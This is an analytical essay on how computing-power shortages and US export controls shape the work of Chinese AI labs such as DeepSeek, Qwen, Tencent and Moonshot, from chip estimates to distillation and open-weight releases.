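By 2026 money had become a problem too. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by the journalist Zhang Yushuo, describes minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors in DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications to computing power, and added that China also invests less capital. DeepSeek had the equivalent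 of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. It believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, but had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute.

The shortage described in the minutes is mainly of training chips. Liang estimated that the largest current models have about 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each word), roughly ten times as many as the best Chinese models. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all the new money on compute.

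That last claim may be too pessimistic about the training run itself, though Liang may have been right about the full cost. At $44,000 each, the H100's original price, $7.4 billion would buy about 168,000 chips. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (word fragment). With 100 trillion tokens and chips running at 40% of their rated speed, the run would take about 12 weeks. This estimate leaves out buildings, electricity, failed experiments and the later stages of training, and it assumes that DeepSeek could buy the chips.

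Other answers from the meeting fit poorly with the idea that everything comes down to compute. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which is a selection despite its title, Liang said that exploratory research needs very few chips and mostly needs ideas. Half of the company's core researchers were labelling data. Liang first blamed this bottleneck on a lack of capital, but two questions later he said the limit was time and had little to do with money or chips.

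Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote about them, and The Low Down worked from an unofficial recording. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round, worth at least 10 billion yuan, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. His frustration suggests that the remarks were not meant for the public, but it doesn't show that they were reported accurately. Liang was also speaking to people deciding whether to pay for more compute, and a state AI fund was among the investors.

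### Why research gets so little

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Qwen's Lin Junyang said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". It isn't clear whether "ours" meant China's or Alibaba's. Lin added, in ChinaTalk's translation, that American labs put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while "delivery" used up the vast majority of Qwen's. Delivery probably includes answering requests from Alibaba Cloud's customers and finishing the many sizes of model they want.

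An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Lab A | Lab B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (units) | 100 | 3 | 33 |
| Share spent on research | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Research compute (units) | 60 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Compute for customers (units) | 40 | 2.4 | 17 |

Lab A has 33 times as much compute as Lab B and spends three times as large a share of it on research, so it has about 100 times as much research compute. Comparing only their chip stocks would badly understate how many more ideas Lab A can test.

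Lab B could also easily lose its research compute. If customer demand grows by a quarter, from 2.4 units to 3, the lab has nothing left for research unless it turns some customers away. But if it gets one extra unit, a third more chips, and gives all of it to the researchers, their compute rises from 0.6 units to 1.6, nearly three times as much. A lab in this position therefore has good reason to complain loudly about a fairly small shipment.

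Lin said that in 2023 the Qwen team had too few chips to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tried out ideas on one with 1.8 billion. Tang Jie of Zhipu regretted that delivery work still took up the time of engineers like Lin who could be doing something more creative.

Capital spending offers a rough check on Lin's estimate. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $20 billion in the quarter to September 2026, or about $80 billion a year at that rate. Four American giants announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, which is about eight times as much. The comparison leaves out ByteDance and includes things other than chips. It also measures new spending, while Lin was describing existing compute, and American companies had been outspending Chinese ones for years. Lin's lower figure of ten times therefore looks plausible. A gap of 100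 times is harder to believe for total compute, though it could hold for research compute.

### Tencent and Alibaba after the November rule

Tencent's chip shortage now limits training rather than its service to customers. In 2025 the company said a lack of chips was holding back its cloud business because it used most of its chips itself. A year later it was renting out more of them, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

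Washington announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad that same week, and Tencent's shares fell. On 18 November its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the rule would not substantially hurt cloud revenue, because the cloud business mostly runs finished models and the newer ones need only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* also reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, thought the rule would probably slow work on the company's next model. In CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Lau says that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

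Lau's admission about training is more convincing than Mitchell's remarks, because Mitchell had an obvious reason to reassure investors that day. Both remarks can be true, since a chip can be good enough to run a model but not to train one.

On an earnings call the next day, Alibaba's Eddie Wu sounded both worried and confident about compute. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026) ("Alibaba's earnings call") reports his prediction that 2027 and 2028 may be China's two tightest years for compute. Wu said the new rule would affect next year's products and services, and that Alibaba might lower both its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. Yicai's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) leads with his more confident claim that Chinese computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected. The company was already training its next Qwen model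 on its own chips, and expected them to support very large training runs by early 2027.

Wu's two claims can both be true if good Chinese chips exist but factories can't yet make enough of them. The claims also suited Wu's audience of investors, who had just seen 34.5 billion yuan flow out of Alibaba in a quarter. A temporary shortage followed by a supply of its own chips explains why growth should be slower next year and faster in 2028.

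### Moonshot's forecast

In the most specific forecast, an unnamed person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute. The Business Times carried the story in late November as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents the chips it uses to train its models and prefers foreign suppliers. The source said that capacity inside China could not replace the lost compute, and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

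This worst case may not happen. The Bureau of Industry and Security may still license existing suppliers, some of which have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe. The "usual" six months between releases is based on only two intervals, from K2 in July 2025 to K2.5 in January 2026, and from K2.5 to K3 in July 2026.

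If Moonshot's release dates depended only on training compute, the predicted doubling of the interval between them would mean that about half of that compute came from abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, estimated in October that overseas rentals could make up about a third of all China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Moonshot would therefore depend more on overseas compute than the average Chinese company. Paul Triolo, now a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, also told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba were the developers that rely more heavily on foreign data centres.

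According to Reuters' sources, better safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot's work and helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that was due in November. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the safeguards mostly affect the later stages of training, which matter for the smaller updates between flagships, while the rental rule threatens the big initial runs. A lab has reason to blame the chip rules for both kinds of delay, because blaming the safeguards would amount to admitting that it had been copying.

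Moonshot has also run short of chips to serve users. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* cites a report by The Information that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of launching K3 because demand had stretched its capacity. Moonshot ran the model largely on H20s, and buyers of large Chinese AI servers were waiting up to six months for delivery.

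### What outsiders estimate

Counts of chips mislead unless they allow for how fast each chip is. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the speed of most of the relevant ones. An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used in training, an A100 312 trillion, Huawei's Ascend 910B 376 trillion and its 910C 752 trillion. Nvidia's H20 manages about 148 trillion. Dividing each by 989 converts them all to H100 equivalents:

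| What the estimate covers | Where it comes from | Reported number | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's stock, mid-2022 | Financial Times, cited by CSIS | Over 10,000 A100s | Over 3,200 |
| DeepSeek's stock, late 2024 | Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, cited by ChinaTalk | 50,000 of the H100's generation | 7,500 if all were H20s, 50,000 if none were |
| DeepSeek's stock, mid-2026 | Unconfirmed minutes, reported by Zhang | 20,000 H-series equivalents | 20,000 if this means H100s |
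| Huawei's output, 2024 | Blablová and Rahman | 200,000 Ascend 910Bs | 76,000 |
| Huawei's target, 2025 | Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs | 150,000–300,000 |
| Nvidia's legal deliveries to China, 2024 | Blablová and Rahman | About 1 million | 150,000 if all were H20s |

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in China looks smaller when measured in computing power instead of number of chips. In 2024 Nvidia delivered five times as many chips there as Huawei made. But the US had banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and if nearly all the chips Nvidia delivered were the weaker H20, they had only about twice the computing power of Huawei's output.

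The two figures for DeepSeek are hard to reconcile. If most of its 20,000 chips arrived in the early summer of 2026, it had fewer than 10,000 before that, far below Patel's guess of 50,000. The gap would shrink if many of the chips Patel counted were H20s. Patel may also have included chips belonging to High-Flyer or guessed too high, or the minutes may be wrong. The firm Patel runs sells research on the chip industry, so it gains publicity from a striking number but would lose credibility with its clients if the number were wrong.

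Converting by rated speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated speed is 76% of the H100's. Huawei's software crashes more often than Nvidia's. Fewer than half the chips that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, produced at this level worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Liang was more optimistic a year later. According to the minutes, DeepSeek considered Huawei's newest system comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and expected most of the software problems to be solved within a year, which left production capacity as the main limit.

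People who estimate China's capacity often have a stake in US policy. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind", which helped the case for letting Nvidia compete there. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, disputed this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, arguing that total computing power matters more than any one chip and that Huawei was probably stuck with an older manufacturing process. McGuire served in the administration that introduced the export controls, so the argument is also a defence of its record. Blablová and Rahman's production figures for Epoch AI, which doesn't sell chips, are the most useful here, but they date from July 2025 and Huawei has presumably made more chips since.

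### Do the labs exaggerate?

Labs probably have more chips than they admit, since no company would mention banned chips on an earnings call. A Chinese trade publication reported in June 2026 that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's banned B300 chips directly instead of through middlemen, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* estimated that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in a few months of 2025. At $44,000 each, that would be about 23,000 H100s, or fewer if the smugglers charged more.

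Companies with enough chips would have little reason to pay extra, and risk American penalties, to get more. Their treatment of customers also suggests a real shortage. Moonshot turned away people who wanted to pay for K3. A year earlier, it had publicly admitted that K2 was painfully slow, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. These episodes cost the companies money or embarrassed them in front of users, so they are better evidence than what founders tell investors. But they mostly concern the compute needed to run models for users. The best evidence of a shortage for training is that Tencent admitted a delay was likely, even though it had good reason to sound calm.

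Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, is the best-known figure to play down the shortage. Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reports that he told programming contestants in November 2025 to expect a surplus of computing power. Ren was talking about a coming era, and Huawei benefits if customers believe Chinese chips will be plentiful. A year later, Wu expected the shortage to get worse.

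A lab can also be short of chips while others in China go underused, such as those in small clusters that ChinaTalk's Skeptic described. Liang made a related complaint to investors that far too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model and spreading resources thin. American rules didn't cause this duplication, and loosening them wouldn't fix it.

Beijing's import limits also contribute to the shortage. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had at least twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025. Reports of the Tencent and Alibaba calls quote Lau and Wu on the American rule, but not on the Chinese government's reluctance to let those chips in.

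## What labs do because compute is scarce

Chinese labs respond to the chip shortage by getting more out of each chip, switching to Chinese chips, renting foreign chips abroad, learning from other labs' models, and giving up some of their plans. They would probably do some of this anyway, since labs with plenty of chips also want to save money.

### Making each chip go further

The best-known way to save compute is to use only part of a model for each token. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of each layer consists of many small networks called experts. A component called a router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores.

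DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a very large model of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. Each expert layer has 384 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one more that processes every token.

DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that takes

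6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

On 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, the run would last about two weeks. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would take about 15 months. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably also be more capable.

The technique reduces calculation but not memory use. Engineers must still keep all 1.6 trillion parameters loaded, because the next token may need different experts. The technique therefore suits a lab with Nvidia's H20s, which are slow at calculation but have 96 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 80 in the usual H100. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, another mixture-of-experts model, on H20s.

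DeepSeek also reduced the computation and storage needed for long documents by compressing the results that a model saves from earlier text and reuses. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much storage as the previous version.

Labs sometimes use such savings to build bigger models rather than to get by with fewer chips. Moonshot's paper *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, while K2 used about 33 billion, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). In its launch post, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot boasts of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier".

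### Chinese chips and the engineers who adapt to them

Experts in a large model sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them. The first American export rules led Nvidia to slow these links in the chips it made for China. DeepSeek's engineers worked around slow links by dividing the experts into small groups, so that chips can send data for one group while calculating for another. They report that this made V4 run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

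In the paper, DeepSeek then tells chipmakers that a link carrying one byte for every 6,144 calculations is fast enough for V4-Pro, and suggests they use any further space on the chip for something other than a faster link. At the AGI-Next summit in January, Qwen's Lin Junyang wondered whether a lab could go further and design its next model and chip together, according to ChinaTalk. Scarcity makes this attractive but isn't the only reason to try it, since Google has ample money and has designed its own AI chips for years.

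Job advertisements give some idea of how far labs have moved to Chinese chips. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements collected in June 2026 from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Companies have a reason to be accurate in job advertisements that they may not have when talking to investors, because advertising for the wrong skills gets them the wrong engineers.

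ByteDance advertised for experts in Nvidia's software to make its models run faster. In another advertisement, it preferred people who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. Zhipu boasted that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but that model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that labs often use Chinese chips to run models but rarely for the first, longest stage of training a large one. The advertisements don't show how many chips of each kind a company has, and a single opening for an Ascend specialist may mean only that the company is curious about the chips.

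Visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the following month heard much the same, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of their accounts published through the Asia Society. Alvin Wang Graylin called scarcity a "managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that labs still trained their best models abroad on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

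Graylin points out that scarce compute also takes up engineers' time, because people have to adapt each model to Chinese chips and tune it. Some of them could otherwise be finding new ways to save compute. Chinese labs may find it easier than American labs would to put people on this work, since they have few chips and many capable graduates. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs ask for an average of 1.6 years' experience, against 5.5 at American labs, and recruit heavily from universities.

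Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 joins up to 8,192 chips. Graylin expects this to help more with training than with lowering the cost of answering users. Paul Triolo expected the Atlas 950's first customers to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds and telecoms companies. He thought Moonshot and Alibaba would start by moving smaller jobs to it and keep their main training runs on Nvidia chips as long as they could reliably get them.

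DeepSeek seems to have gone further. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported in November that DeepSeek was training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips. Harvard researcher Hao Chen says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that DeepSeek didn't train V4 on Nvidia hardware either. DeepSeek itself makes a weaker claim, that it tested part of its software on both kinds of chip. A strong V5 would be much better evidence that Chinese chips can train a flagship.

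Even then, Huawei would have to make enough of them. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will provide only 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as American production.

### Renting abroad

Scarcity explains offshore chip rental better than it explains the labs' other choices, because a lab that could buy Nvidia's best chips at home would have little reason to train its models in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported that companies were hurrying to rent chips abroad before Washington could tighten its rules. The new rule came a week later, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

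Prices also suggest that labs want these chips badly. A rack of Nvidia's B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards this year to help cover the shortfall. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that some companies were looking into data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China.

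Most of this does not appear in job advertisements. Wu and colleagues found advertisements from Moonshot for people to buy cloud capacity and from DeepSeek for staff at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but none that mentioned foreign clouds.

The calm Graylin found in July therefore depended partly on the offshore chips that Washington targeted in November. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, described the mood after the rule as "worried" but not yet depressed, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Chen's online post about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely in the industry before it disappeared. Companies that build applications on existing models were much less affected, because few of them train their own.

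### Learning from other models

Distillation saves work because the weaker model learns from finished answers instead of finding good ones by trial and error. Labs also do it with their own models. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used their outputs to train V4 in all of them.

The dispute is over labs that learn from competitors' models without permission. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. In July, Moonshot had denied that its K3 model's performance came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design. But a person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's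 and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

A shortage of chips encourages distillation, but so does a shortage of good data or time. An article in Lawfare argues that Chinese cities also give labs a motive to distill by competing to reward AI companies, for example with vouchers for compute, and that sanctions on labs don't address this motive.

### What labs give up

A lab with few chips can't risk many failures. Suppose each new idea has a 10% chance of working. A lab that can test 20 ideas has an 88% chance of at least one success, but a lab that can test two has only a 19% chance. The second lab would be wise to copy something that already works.

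Tencent's Yao Shunyu said at the January summit that people in China "prefer to work on safer problems". They will take on the initial training of a large model, which is hard but proven, but are more reluctant to try long-term memory or models that keep learning after release, because nobody knows whether these can work. Yao mostly blamed the economy, the business environment and culture for this, so more chips might not change it much.

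Even DeepSeek, one of the more adventurous labs, was sometimes cautious. The V4 paper calls the design "bold", but says that to reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components it had already tested, which left the model rather complicated. Removing the unnecessary components takes more experiments, which a lab short of chips may have to put off.

Start-ups also advertise for a narrower range of work than larger companies do. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring mainly for language models, while ByteDance and Alibaba were also hiring for robotics and wearable devices. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger companies' supply chains and freedom to make big research bets, not to their chips.

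Safety testing may also suffer. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American restrictions leave labs with less compute for it, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, because testing a model thoroughly takes a lot of machine time, but anyone who wants more chips also has a reason to make this argument. Graylin found that the leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, and that regulators care most about politically sensitive content. Such a lab might well use extra chips to serve customers or train its next model instead of testing for safety.

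Triolo was more hopeful about testing outside the companies, and described the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as technically strong at it. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see a company's model before release. Finding out whether scarcity reduces safety testing would require knowing what share of its compute a lab spends on tests before and after a large delivery of chips.

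### Why labs give their models away

A shortage of compute could plausibly lead a lab to release its model's weights. A lab that can't serve everyone who wants its model can let people run it on their own chips. Outsiders also use their own compute to improve the model.

Lin says Qwen began releasing small models after a junior colleague suggested releasing the one the team used to save compute in experiments. The colleague wanted students who had even less compute to be able to finish their degrees on time. Lin thought the model was almost unusable and didn't see the point. Then phone makers asked for a slightly bigger one, and the range grew from there. The compute shortage explains why the first small model existed, but Qwen released it to help students and added more because people wanted them.

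Business reasons for releasing models for free matter more now. Graylin reports that Chinese customers pay little for text and general assistants, so labs increasingly depend on foreign demand, and free models are good advertising abroad. Foreign demand matters more to some companies than others. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, while Zhipu earned 9.8%. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and Graylin thinks its valuation rests partly on its reputation as a national champion.

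Labs can also learn from what outsiders do with their models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,981 Chinese and American open models. Outsiders' best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models.

Compute scarcity alone doesn't determine whether a lab releases its models openly. Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models even though they have far more compute than Chinese labs. Alibaba is short of compute but has kept some of its models closed, which lab leaders in Shanghai called a business decision.

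Jin and colleagues find a connection between American restrictions and the use of open models. They counted how often developers copied ("forked") projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024. Copies of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks.

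The paper's method for identifying Chinese developers is crude. It counts every copy made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese group includes copies made during Europe's working day and New York's morning. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 announcement, and that release alone could have increased copying.

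The study also measures what developers use, not why companies release their weights. Jin and colleagues present their results as associations and note that Chinese policy encouraged open innovation as early as 2015, long before the chip controls.

Beijing's wishes may come to matter more than any of these motives. Xi Jinping repeated China's commitment to open-source AI at the Shanghai conference. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, found this notable because of recent speculation that companies might have to stop releasing their models openly. Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that month that officials were considering restricting exports of the most advanced models. The lab leaders told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models, so they may not have known about the plan, or it may have been narrower than the reports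 suggested.

### Does scarcity breed innovation?

Lin argued at the January summit that scarcity can help, because rich labs waste chips on models that turn out not to be useful, while poor ones have to fit their methods closely to their machines. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at Davos that Chinese companies perform comparably to frontier labs with 1% of the resources, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*. Liang Wenfeng reportedly put DeepSeek's figure at about 5%, so Zhang's 1% is probably a sales pitch.

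Testing the claim means imagining how the same labs, with the same people, would have done if they had been able to buy any chips they wanted since 2022. The strong form of the claim is that they would have made less progress. A weaker form is that they would have made different discoveries, with fewer about saving compute.

The weaker claim is probably true, since DeepSeek would have had less reason to design around slow links if it had always had fast ones. In late November, while its much larger GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size. Gupta and colleagues point out that American university labs, which are also short of good chips, use similar tricks, so the shortage seems to matter more than anything specific to China.

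Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese research on saving compute after the 2022 controls. But their measure was the number of Chinese papers minus the number of American ones, and China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly. The difference could have widened even if Chinese researchers' interest in efficiency had stayed the same.

Chinese labs evidently think more chips would help them, which counts against the strong form of the argument. Moonshot expects to release major models half as often if it loses its overseas compute, and Chinese buyers pay nearly five times the usual price for banned chips.

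Rich labs can use the same methods to save compute. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B activates four of 128 experts for each token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. Rich labs also invent such methods, and Chinese labs use some of them. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large with a compact number format from Google and software from Microsoft, and DeepSeek stabilised V4's training partly with a technique for which it cites OpenAI.

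A more efficient method helps a lab catch up only while the method stays secret or is hard to copy, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods. Suppose, for example, a rich lab has ten times the compute of a poor one, and both labs' effective compute (chips multiplied by efficiency) triples every year. The poor lab is then about 25 months behind. If it finds a way to double its efficiency, the gap shrinks to about 18 months, but it returns to 25 once the rich lab adopts the same method.

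Each technique also has limits. As engineers add experts to a model, choosing among them and moving data between chips take up more of the time saved, so a lab can't keep saving compute this way forever.

The chip shortage may help China's chip industry more than its models. Hao Chen says that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from under 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later, and that the controls created a "sense of urgency". Part of that rise came from barring Nvidia, the market leader, from selling its best chips in China. But Huawei also gained customers who will help improve its software, and it might not have had them if they could all have bought Nvidia's chips.

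Supporters of the controls reply that they were meant to create a two-generation gap and keep engineers busy adapting to it. Critics answer that China's workarounds will last, while Washington can change its rules at any time. Graylin judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". Graylin thinks the controls do burden Chinese labs, but that the labs have made adapting part of how they work, so tightening the rules further would achieve less and do more harm to trust and to American companies' revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* describes a panel whose speakers thought the controls had helped preserve the American lead at the frontier.

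ByteDance and Tencent began receiving H200 chips in August 2026, which allows a partial test of whether scarcity drives their research. If it does, they should publish fewer methods for saving compute over the following year than they used to, and labs that got no H200s should not show the same drop.

### Racing or adapting?

Most of these choices suit a lab trying to catch up. Distillation requires a better model to train from, and cautious research means using methods that others have shown to work. DeepSeek's paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the leading models.

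Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to choose good Nvidia chips over Chinese ones, whereas a company motivated by national rivalry might do the reverse. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips for V5 may be a better example of rivalry, but the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and any lab might reasonably want a supplier that Washington can't cut off. Graylin's contacts most often asked for the United States to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists, so they still wanted to do business with Americans.

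Chinese labs show less sign of racing to be first to AGI. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish designs that a lab in such a race would probably keep secret. Serving customers uses most of Qwen's compute, and Moonshot reportedly wanted 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve users. Practitioners in Shanghai defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

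Moonshot is harder to classify. Its president sat on the Davos panel, whose speakers broadly agreed that China doesn't treat AI as a race centred on AGI, compute or ever-larger models, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Six months later, the company released the world's largest open model and advertised its size. It may simply have wanted to stand out from other Chinese labs. The Shanghai exhibition featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026, so a start-up has good reason to worry about surviving at home.

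A lab that is only adapting to a shortage should change its behaviour when the shortage ends. If the US and Chinese governments let labs buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, a company that cared mainly about its products would probably stop adapting its flagship models to Huawei's chips. A company that wanted China to be independent of the United States would keep adapting them at its own expense. A company racing to build AGI first would put most of the new chips into its largest training run, even if its customers had to wait.
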